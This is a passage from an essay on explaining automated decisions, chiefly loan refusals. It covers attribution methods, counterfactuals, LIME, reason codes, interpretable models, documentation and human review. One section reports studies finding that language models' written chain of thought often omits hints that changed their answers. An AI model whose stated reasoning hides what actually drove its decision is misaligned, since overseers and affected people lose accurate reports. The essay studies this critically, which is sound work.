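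The same applicant can also be compared with somebody who has a clean record but no steady job, and who scores 30. These two people differ only in their records, so the record accounts for all 30 points and the job for none.

Both calculations are correct. In the first, the job is the main reason for the low score, and in the second it isn't a reason at all. They differ because the first explains why she scored 90 points below one person, and the second explains why she scored 30 points below another. The model's complexity can't be the cause, since nothing about the model is hidden here. The second calculation is a poor explanation of the refusal, because the lender would also refuse the person it compares her with.

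In practice, lenders often compare an applicant with an average over many people. A lender whose customers are mostly students with clean records and no steady job could get something close to the second answer without intending to. The lender would still refuse an applicant who acted on either answer. She would score 30 the next time if she followed the second answer and cleaned up her record, or 40 if she followed the first and found a job.

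### Searching for the nearest change

To find a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the Court of Justice suggested, a program looks for the altered application x′ that is closest to her real one, x, among those the model f would approve:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

Here d is the distance, or the size of the change. Adding only a job gives 40 and adding only a clean record gives 30, so the search has to change both. The lender can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with a steady job and a clean record.

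In a 2018 law article, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions without examining the model's inner workings. Finding a counterfactual only requires submitting altered applications and looking at the results. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation the same way, which is a considerable advantage over an attribution.

Someone still has to choose how to measure distance, such as how many months of steady work count as much as one missed payment, and whether the program may suggest changing the applicant's age. With a large model, there are often many applications at about the same distance from hers that would be approved, and the lender can pick which to mention. The advice may also stop being correct when the lender retrains its model.

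### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the applicant. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, set out how it works:

1. The program makes many altered versions of the applicant's data and runs the original model on each.
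2. It gives more weight to versions that resemble her.
3. It fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few facts.
4. It reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple formula g that minimises Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g). Here f is the model, each z is an altered version, π(z) is that version's closeness to the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g.

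In the loan example, giving the four possible applicants equal weight produces the formula −5 + 50 × job + 40 × record, which is wrong by 5 points for everyone. Ignoring the most distant applicant, who differs in both facts, produces 40 × job + 30 × record. This formula is exactly right for the other three but predicts 70 for the applicant with both, who scores 90. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics can't determine how fast the weight should fall with distance.

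They also invent a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their admission test scores and college grades. A straight line fitted around students with a test score of 165 matches the network well near that score. At 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the actual requirement is at least 3.4. LIME would fit a new line for a student who already had 175. But a rejected student with 165 who used her own line to see how a higher test score would help could be misled, because the line is inaccurate at 175.

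### Ranked reason codes

American lenders usually send a short ranked list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. With a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with a reference and lists the largest shortfalls. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two references: the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the average for all applicants. These can produce different lists, as in this invented case with a pass mark of 60:

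| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Time at address | 10 | 20 | 35 |

She is 25 points short on her payment record and 10 on her address when compared with the first reference, but 15 short on her payment record and 25 on her address when compared with the second. The lender could therefore list either factor first and still follow the commentary. If the lender uses a complex model that doesn't assign points, it can rank Shapley values instead, but it still has to choose a reference to compare her with.

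### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had run into methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

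The researchers then applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. One data set contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, taken from the records of COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in largely opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German data set with twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. It was strongest on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, but methods that work pixel by pixel did not.

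Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may measure different things, as the two Shapley calculations above do. But people use them as if they measured the same thing. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

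*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about its decisions. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Someone can also deliberately build a system so that explanation methods give a false account of how it decides.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Some methods can mislead people even when the software calculates everything perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score, as 50 and 40 add up to 90. It is linear if, whenever the model only adds up a separate contribution from each fact, each fact's share depends only on its own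 contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

A model that uses a single fact is enough to show the problem. Suppose two models each give a score of 50 to an applicant who earns 30,000 and 40 to one who earns 20,000. Any complete method that compares these applicants must give income a share of +10 under both models. The first model's score rises steadily with income, but the second's rises to 60 at an income of 25,000 and then falls. A small pay rise would therefore help the higher earner under the first model and hurt her under the second, and the share of +10 doesn't show which effect to expect.

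The theorem extends this to models with many facts. Imagine that a user looks at an attribution and guesses whether raising a fact would raise the score. Let sensitivity be her chance of being right about models where it would, and specificity her chance of being right about models where it wouldn't, both in the worst case. Then:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

She could reach 1 by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

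The result applies only to families of models flexible enough to bend between the comparison and the applicant, as neural networks can. Most attribution methods are reliable for a plain weighted sum. The worst case may also be rare among models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight data sets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on which direction of change would raise the output and on whether the output responded much to a fact. Some simpler methods, including LIME, did better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

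Shapley values are still true. The +10 correctly describes why one applicant scored higher than the other. But Shapley values mislead people who read them as advice, or who take a value near zero as proof that a fact doesn't matter. For example, researchers who studied the rules for joining clinical trials treated rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of changing the fact and rerunning the model as often as the question requires. An applicant usually can't do that, but her lender or an auditor can.

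### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An explanation can be true of the model and still depend on chance in how the model was trained. Suppose a lender's records contain four loans. The two borrowers who repaid had no missed payments and had lived at their address for more than five years. The two who defaulted had each missed three payments and had lived at their address for less than two years. Both rules from the earlier example of Lenders A and B, "at most one missed payment" and "at least five years at the same address", fit all four loans.

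A new applicant has missed three payments, and she moved house a year ago. Both rules refuse her, but the true reason is her missed payments under the first and her address under the second. The reason she hears depends on which rule the developers kept. In a larger model, which rule they ended up with may have depended on the random numbers used to start the training.

Statisticians call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which several people give different accounts of a killing. The American statistician Leo Breiman applied the film's name to such models in 2001. He noted that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and that many of the resulting models usually fit almost equally well.

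A better explanation method can't fix this, because each explanation is already accurate. The lender could retrain the model several times and see whether the reasons stay the same. If they change, whether the applicant's address was "the" reason depends as much on the lender's choice of model as on her.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models simple enough to read. A simple explanation of a lender's black box must be wrong about some applicants unless it matches the black box in every case, and then the lender could use the explanation itself to make its decisions.

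This argument is strong against approximations such as LIME but weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of one case without reproducing the model.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin's best-known counterexample is a rule list that a program derived from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest in any of these cases, and otherwise predicts none:

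- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The defendant has more than three earlier offences.

Babic and Cohen report that this list is as accurate on those records as COMPAS, whose maker keeps its method secret. That isn't a demanding standard, since COMPAS is wrong about a third of the time on those records. Still, it is hard to see what defendants gain from the secrecy. Anyone can see that the list uses sex and age, and can object to it.

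In 2018 the credit-scoring firm FICO held a competition to explain black-box predictions about loans. Rudin's team entered a transparent model instead and reported that it predicted about as well as the black boxes they had tried.

Rudin also argues that such results should be expected in general, because when many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues counter that requiring a simple model leaves fewer models to choose from, so the best one available may be worse. That is logically true, but we can't infer from it how large the loss is, and the loss could be zero. In Babic and Cohen's invented law school, the straight-line rule misclassifies nine of 150 students and the neural network misclassifies six.

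How much accuracy a simple model loses probably depends on the data. Rudin's claim is about tables of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments. A medical scan consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing separately, and there may be no readable rule that performs as well as an opaque model. Babic and Cohen conclude that the law shouldn't require simple models everywhere. They would make developers start with a simple model and use an opaque one only if there is evidence that it suits the task better. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they might insist on simple models even if they were somewhat less accurate. Starting with a simple model and requiring evidence for an opaque one seems right for consumer credit too, where the lender can measure the loss of accuracy before claiming there is one.

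In the loan example, an applicant who can read the four-line table sees that she needs both a job and a clean record. She doesn't need anyone to choose a comparison for her or to name a main reason.

### Are after-the-fact explanations insincere?

Babic and Cohen criticize methods like LIME and SHAP more harshly, calling them "insincere-by-design". They imagine a judge who denies a prisoner parole. The judge's clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The clerk tells the prisoner that he was refused because he hadn't earned one. This explanation fits the data, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. Babic and Cohen say that explanation software produces reasons in much the same way.

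The comparison is unfair to some methods. The clerk has only one morning's decisions to go on, but LIME can run the model again on any number of altered cases. It is more like a clerk who can ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma in the file, and so learn whether the diploma makes a difference. The comparison fits better when the software has only a record of past decisions.

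Babic and Cohen also object that the software gives different people different explanations. In their law school example, the formula that explains one student's rejection would have admitted another student whom the school also rejected. If the two students compared their explanations, they would feel deceived. But one rule can produce different reasons that are all true. The lender in the loan example requires both a job and a clean record, so it refuses a woman with only a job because of her record, and a man with only a clean record because he has no job. The objection is stronger when a lender presents a local approximation as the rule it applies to everybody.

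The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield doubts that sincerity matters so much. In her view, people who ask for reasons want to know that a decision follows the rules of their community. A bank could therefore cite any legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know what determined the model's score.

Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences out of racism and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate reason, but the judge never mentions it when sentencing white defendants. Anyone who read the opinions one by one would miss the discrimination. Babic and Cohen accept that human judges often can't know their own motives, so the law has to accept the reasons they state. With a simple model, though, the operator can produce the reasons that determined the result, and Babic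 and Cohen see no excuse for accepting anything less. Their argument is convincing for credit decisions, where the applicant wants to know what to change, because a legitimate reason that played no part in the decision would lead her to change the wrong thing.

Other philosophers defend explanations that are only approximately true. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations that don't reproduce how the colleagues reached their judgements. An approximation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different. They acknowledge evidence against their view, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts such methods in scientific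 research if the explanations are presented as approximations and researchers test them rigorously.

A lender that met Oh's conditions would avoid much of the charge of insincerity, since it would be openly offering an estimate and not pretending to know more. A typical refusal letter meets neither condition, because it lists the "principal reasons" without indicating that another method or comparison might have produced a different list.

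### When a language model writes its own reasons

Nicholson Price, a law professor who reviewed Babic and Cohen's article for Jotwell in 2025, observed that users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but that this doesn't mean they can trust the reply. Many language models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a lender's model writes that an applicant has missed two payments and then recommends refusal, the text looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

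*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets conditions for treating a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its decision. The steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the text must include every critical cause. The reasoning needn't be correct. If a model refused someone because of an arithmetic mistake, a faithful account would include that mistake.

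Researchers often test for missing causes by planting a hint. They ask a model an exam question, then ask it again with an added remark, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the remark. The main results from 2025 are:

| Experiment | Model | How often it acknowledged a hint that changed its answer |
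|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | A DeepSeek model without that training | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% on average |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% on average |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives Chen and colleagues' result as less than 20%, which was true of many kinds of hint but not of the averages. The gap between the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the type of hint matters a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chua and Evans used only hints that tempt the model to agree with somebody, on a single exam. Companies have since replaced all these models, and exam questions are not loan applications, so neither 25% nor 59% is a reliable estimate for a lender's system today. But the experiments show that a fact can change a model's answer without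 appearing in its stated reasons. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that even the order of multiple-choice options can do this.

In a second kind of test, researchers delete or alter some steps of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this method greatly exaggerates how far answers depend on the reasoning, because disrupting the usual format itself changes what a model does. It still found a modest but statistically reliable dependence when it compared real reasoning with neutral filler text.

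A correct answer isn't good evidence that the stated reasons produced it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on steps that did not logically support it. This dependence was stronger when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that a lender could use on its own decisions. The lender changes the facts given as decisive in the model's reasoning, runs the model again, and checks whether the result changes as that reasoning implied. If the reason given for refusing an applicant was two missed payments, the model should treat her better once they are removed. The lender should check the score as well as the decision. In the loan example, clearing the record of an applicant with no job raises her score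 from 0 to 30, but the lender still refuses her. A tester who checked only the decision would wrongly conclude that her record had no effect.

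## Does a reason that makes sense show that a decision was justified?

From here on, we assume that the reason a lender gives is the one that determined the model's result. A refused applicant then knows why she was refused, but the reason may still be a bad one.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that lawyers and computer scientists have worked hard on describing a model's rules but have mostly left it to the audience to decide whether those rules are acceptable. People then rely on intuition, often without noticing that they have moved from asking what the rules are to asking whether they are acceptable.

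### Complicated rules and strange rules

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when it is too complex for anyone to follow in practice. They ask whether a person could run the model in her head, or at least predict how changing one fact would affect the score. This is harder when the score jumps suddenly, or when it rises with income up to a point and then falls.

A model is nonintuitive when people can read the rule but can't think why it would hold. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines marketers who use the fruit someone usually eats for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to her. Such a rule might fit on one line, and anybody could apply it, but they couldn't say why the pattern exists or whether it will last.

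A model can be too complex to follow without relying on facts that seem irrelevant, and the reverse is also possible. One that combines hundreds of facts about income and debt may be impossible to follow even though each fact is an obvious one to use. Shapley values, counterfactuals and simple models all help with complexity, but a lender that replaced its black box with a readable model might find that nobody could see why the rule used the facts it did.

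Some critics would restrict models to causal relationships, hoping to get rules that make sense. Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be as odd as the correlations. A person's behaviour may depend on her mood, how she slept and what she ate. Proving that breakfast affected people's taste in shoes would not make it easier to decide whether a firm should use that fact.

### From "this is the rule" to "this rule is acceptable"

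According to Selbst and Barocas, people value explanations for several reasons, and only one of them concerns whether the decision was justified.

One reason to explain a decision to the person it affects is respect. In Kafka's *The Trial*, a bureaucracy never tells the defendant what he is accused of, and most readers feel that this alone wrongs him. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people may accept even an unwelcome result if they think they were treated properly during the procedure.

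Explanations also have a practical use, since an applicant who learns that she needs a longer payment record can work on it. Selbst and Barocas support this use but point out that it takes the rule as given. The applicant learns how to do better under the rule, and responsibility for a bad result shifts from the designers to her.

People can debate whether a rule is proper once they know what it is. A medical example shows how this is supposed to work. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare, and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was in the data because asthma patients watched their breathing and came to hospital early, and staff treated them faster and more closely. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who needed that treatment. Anyone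 who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong with the rule.

Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had linked skin cancer, rather than asthma, to a different risk. A doctor would have no ready reason to believe or doubt that link, and rereading the rule wouldn't help her decide whether it was an accident of the data.

Even when people can explain why a model relies on a feature, their explanation may be weak evidence that its decisions are justified. Researchers used LIME to examine a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and found that it relied mainly on snow in the background. This mistake seems easy to explain because wolves live in snowy places, but the opposite association would be just as easy to explain because huskies pull sledges. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal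 had been in the snow and had to look it up.

### Valid patterns that look odd, and bad ones that look sensible

One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser shows someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. He may be right, but he thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it adds no evidence for the pattern. If the pattern holds for new employees year after year, it is a useful predictor even if it seems silly.

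Intuition can't settle such cases, so people fall back on a default. Selbst and Barocas observe that computer scientists tend to keep a strange rule unless it is obviously wrong. Some legal scholars would instead reject a strange rule that disadvantages a protected group unless it can be explained. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by musical taste, which is related to both job performance and membership of a protected group. They would hold the employer liable unless it could explain why musical taste predicts performance.

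A default against the employer is easier to defend than Selbst and Barocas allow, because the employer can investigate the pattern and a rejected applicant can't. They are right that some unknown trait might affect both taste and performance, so the employer could lose the case over a legitimate predictor.

A bad rule that sounds sensible may cause more trouble than one that doesn't, because nobody thinks to question it. The Federal Reserve Board has recommended that lenders use facts with a "nexus" to creditworthiness. Time at the current address would seem to qualify, since people who stay in one place sound reliable. The applicant, the loan officer and a judge might all agree and still be wrong, because whether this is true of a particular lender's customers is a question of fact.

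### Fifty true reasons

In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years and approves everyone else. This rule excludes 40 people in Group A and 10 in Group B. In both groups, nine out of ten applicants would repay, whether or not they had moved recently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
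| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Refused for a short address history | 40 | 10 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 36 | 9 |
| Approved | 60 | 90 |
| Approved and repay | 54 | 81 |

Of the 150 people who get a loan, 135 (90%) repay it. If the lender had approved all 200 applicants, 180 (also 90%) would have repaid, so the rule does not make the loans safer. Under the rule, the lender rejects 45 people who would have repaid. Of these, 36 are in Group A, whose members are approved only two-thirds as often as those in Group B.

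The lender sends each of the 50 people it refused a letter saying that they haven't lived at their address for long enough. The letter is true, and they can check it against their own records. A counterfactual explanation would also be true, because the lender would have approved them if they had lived there for two years. They may well think the decision was reasonable.

A refused applicant can't tell from her own letter that the two groups are refused at different rates. Even if all 50 refused applicants compared letters, they would count 40 people from Group A and 10 from Group B but wouldn't know how many people in each group had applied. If 400 people from Group A and 100 from Group B had applied, both groups would have a refusal rate of 10%.

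Applicants rejected under a rule against recent movers can't find out that the rule is useless, since none of them got a loan to repay. The lender may not know either. It would have to look at loans it made before it adopted the rule, or approve some recent movers and see whether they repaid.

### Asking the developers why

Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document their choices, so that an overseer can ask why the rules are what they are. The record would cover what the operator wanted, the limits it worked under, how these affected the model, and what staff do with the results.

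In lending, for example, one firm may want to minimise defaults and another to maximise profit, so they would train their models to predict different outcomes. One lender might automatically refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 50%, while a credit union with the same model might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use an accurate prediction of default to find vulnerable people who would accept a high interest rate, and nobody could discover this by examining the model.

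Selbst and Barocas use a hypothetical lender to show how records would help in court. The lender's model uses social media data that reliably predict default, although nobody knows why. The model rejects a disproportionate share of Black applicants, and some of those rejected sue. If the lender has to give an intuitive reason for using the data, it loses, because its engineer can say only that the data correlate with default.

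With proper records, she might be able to show that the racial gap was wider when her team left out the social media data. Forbidding the use of that data would then harm the people who sued. Or she might show that more obvious facts predicted default equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas think a court should hear that defence too, though they concede that a justification based on cost is harder to assess.

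For the address rule, the record might show that the developers tested address history, found that it added nothing, and kept it because lenders had always used it. That would be very damaging. If the record shows that nobody tested it, a court could order a test.

But the team might record only that it included address history "as an established indicator of stability". An overseer who found that convincing would be relying on intuition, as the applicant did when she read her letter. To be useful here, the record has to include repayment and refusal rates for people with short address histories and for people with long ones. Selbst and Barocas do call for careful testing, but they put more weight on developers' reasons for their choices, which can make sense even when the resulting rule is bad.

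They accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation, but they expect checking for common faults to become part of ordinary care as those faults become known. This is probably the best argument for keeping records. A lender that never checked whether recent movers repay their loans has been careless, even if they turn out not to.

An impact assessment could make such records public before anyone uses the model. Otherwise the operator could keep them private until a court or regulator asked for them.

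### Who has to challenge the decision

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object to relying on individual rights because these rights put the work on the person with the least power. Europeans had long been able to ask organisations for their personal data, but few ordinary people did. The people who used the right effectively were mainly journalists and insiders who knew how a company organised its data. Edwards and Veale expected even fewer people to use a right to an explanation. Legal aid is scarce, and the authorities meant to help often lack staff and expertise.

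Someone in Group A who wanted to challenge the address rule would have to doubt a plausible reason, find other people who had been refused, and obtain figures that only the lender has. This would probably take until months after she needed the money. Edwards and Veale also point out that even a successful challenge often comes too late for the person who brings it.

More detailed explanations would not solve this. Edwards and Veale praise a 2016 French law that covers administrative decisions, including those where a program only assists an official. On request, the agency must disclose the data it used and, where appropriate, the weights it applied to the person's case. If a public lender in France used the address rule, an applicant could learn how much her address counted, but she still would not learn whether recent movers repay their loans.

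Many people could pool their explanations, but this is difficult to organise. Before one British election, volunteers installed a browser tool that recorded the political advertisements they saw, but the sample was partial and unrepresentative. Edwards and Veale also complained that the EU lacked class actions, but a 2020 directive has since let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over data protection.

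In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) had already warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people believe they have a remedy when they don't. They compare explanations with online privacy policies. Hardly anyone reads these and nobody can negotiate them, but a firm can still say its users consented. In the same way, the lender could point to its 50 letters as proof that it treats applicants openly.

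The burden that a right to an explanation places on individuals is a good reason not to make explanation the main safeguard, but a weaker reason to stop giving explanations. Edwards and Veale would keep the right alongside other measures. Some of the burden also depends on how the law is written. American lenders often have to send applicants their reasons without being asked, so an applicant can benefit from the right without knowing she has it.

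### Why people should get reasons anyway

If a clerk typed 2025 instead of 2015 as the year an applicant moved in, the applicant would know something was wrong as soon as she read the letter explaining her refusal. An auditor who compared refusal rates across all 200 applicants would almost certainly miss the error. The explanation gives her a basis for an appeal that no group statistic can provide.

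An explanation may help someone even when they can't change the result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a patient's request because of an existing illness. The patient can't get rid of the illness, but if she knows the reason, she can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. This partly answers the complaint that practical explanations leave the rule unchallenged, since a voter may want to change the rule itself.

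Taylor doesn't conclude that everybody has a right to an explanation. She follows the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh in holding that people have a right to something only if their reasons for wanting it are strong enough to justify the burden on whoever has to provide it. Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people need, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. She also says that nobody can judge fairness without knowing how the operator treats other people. The address example supports her point about fairness, but an outcome test would miss mistakes like the clerk's.

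Defenders of explanation also point out that we demand reasons from human officials, whose brains nobody can inspect. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that people normally justify a decision by describing beliefs and desires. A judge might have given a light sentence, for instance, because he believed that the offender was remorseful and wanted to reform. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a machine is often enough to assess whether its decision was justified, if people can use the account to predict what the machine will do. Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who would instead hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people.

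The address rule is a problem for Zerilli's view. We can explain the decisions in everyday terms by saying that the lender wants to avoid defaults and believes that recent movers are risky. This explanation correctly predicts all 200 decisions, but the belief is false. If a loan officer gave this reason, we would ask what made her think so, and we should ask the lender the same question.

An officer who applied the rule by hand would also refuse 40 people in one group and 10 in the other, and her reasons would be equally true. But a lender that uses a program has less excuse for missing the disparity, because it can easily run the program on all its past applications and count the refusals in each group.

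### How people respond to the reasons they get

Experiments can help show whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between them.

Other results are less encouraging. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with invented cases that all ended badly for the person concerned, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion and a frozen bank account. The researchers varied the style of explanation; one style, for example, listed how strongly each fact had influenced the result. The style mattered mainly when participants could compare several. When they saw only one, as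 a real applicant normally does, differences between the cases obscured any effect.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several studies of "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information. For example, a lender might write that it refused an application because the application did not meet its criteria. In one study, on a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations changed people's trust as much as real ones did. They increased trust in a second study and reduced the impression of bias in a third, but in both cases only if people thought a human was responsible. An operator can't use high fairness ratings as evidence that its reasons are good, because people sometimes rate empty reasons just as highly.

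People who are asked to evaluate a model may only look for facts it shouldn't use. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts judged a model that used race and gender. Only 10% of those shown an explanation that mentioned both said they trusted the model. Others saw misleading explanations that left out race and gender, and were more willing to trust the same model.

A true explanation can have a similar effect if the model uses a stand-in for a trait such as gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The participants saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which were favourable for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. This is the same two-thirds ratio as in the address example, and it falls below the 80% minimum in a test used in American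 discrimination law. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with women's colleges as the stand-in for gender.

Accurate explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both versions, people who saw explanations made fewer favourable predictions for women than people who didn't. Their predictions were also more accurate, because the researchers had built a link between gender and late payment into the data. The address rule is different because it predicts nothing.

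In the university version, participants who had explanations did better once the researchers told them the model's approval rates for men and women and warned them that a neutral-looking fact can stand in for a protected one. They became more likely to call the model unfair and made more favourable predictions for women. People refused under the address rule lack this kind of information.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions alone, with a machine's advice, and with advice plus a statement about its bias. The statements led to fairer decisions. But the researchers produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people react to such statements but doesn't show whether an operator could supply accurate ones.

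Fairness ratings also can't show whether an explanation helps someone win an appeal. Participants in the experiments by Binns and colleagues read about imaginary people, so they had no records to check and no refusal to overturn. A direct test would put a mistake in some participants' files, vary the wording of the refusal and count how many people found the mistake and got it corrected. "You have lived at your address for five months" ought to help more people than "length of residence", because someone who moved in ten years ago would see at once that the figure was wrong.

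## Do people improve on a machine's recommendation in controlled experiments?

An applicant who spots a wrong figure in a refusal letter can object only after the lender has decided. A loan officer who reviews the machine's recommendation could correct an error before it does any harm. But she has to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, because overriding a right one adds a mistake.

### How selective the person has to be

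Suppose a loan officer and a machine each predict whether 100 applicants will repay. The numbers are invented:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 60 | 20 |
| Machine wrong | 10 | 10 |

On its own, the machine is right 80 times, and the officer is right 70 times. They disagree about 30 applicants. If the officer always knew which answer was right when they disagreed, together they would get 90 right. They would still get the other ten wrong, because both give the same wrong answer for those applicants.

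Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone, which here means getting more than 80 right. Let a be the share of the machine's ten correctable mistakes that the officer overrides, and b the share of the 20 right recommendations she disagrees with and overrides. The number of correct decisions is then:

80 + 10a − 20b

This is more than 80 only if a is more than twice b. An officer who corrects eight of the ten mistakes and wrongly overrides five of the 20 right recommendations reaches 83. If she tosses a coin whenever she disagrees, she overrides about half of each kind and gets about 75. That is better than she would do alone, but worse than the 80 the lender would get by always following the machine.

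Improving on a machine's recommendations gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, an officer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the machine is right in about 28.5 and only the officer in about 3.5. To improve on the machine's accuracy, the officer's override rate must be more than eight times as high in the second group as in the first.

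These comparisons weight all mistakes equally. A benefits agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments could reasonably accept lower overall accuracy if its staff prevented enough wrongful refusals.

### The average result of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people did alone, how an AI system did alone, and how they did together. To compare results across very different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

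On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An officer who tossed a coin to choose between their own judgment and that of a more accurate machine would show the same pattern.

The results varied widely around that average. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as officials do when they grant or refuse a claim. They seemed to do better in tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but only 34 results concerned such tasks and the gain could be due to chance.

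Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same accuracy of AI for different tasks. I've added a last column for perfect selection, on the assumption that the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
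| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

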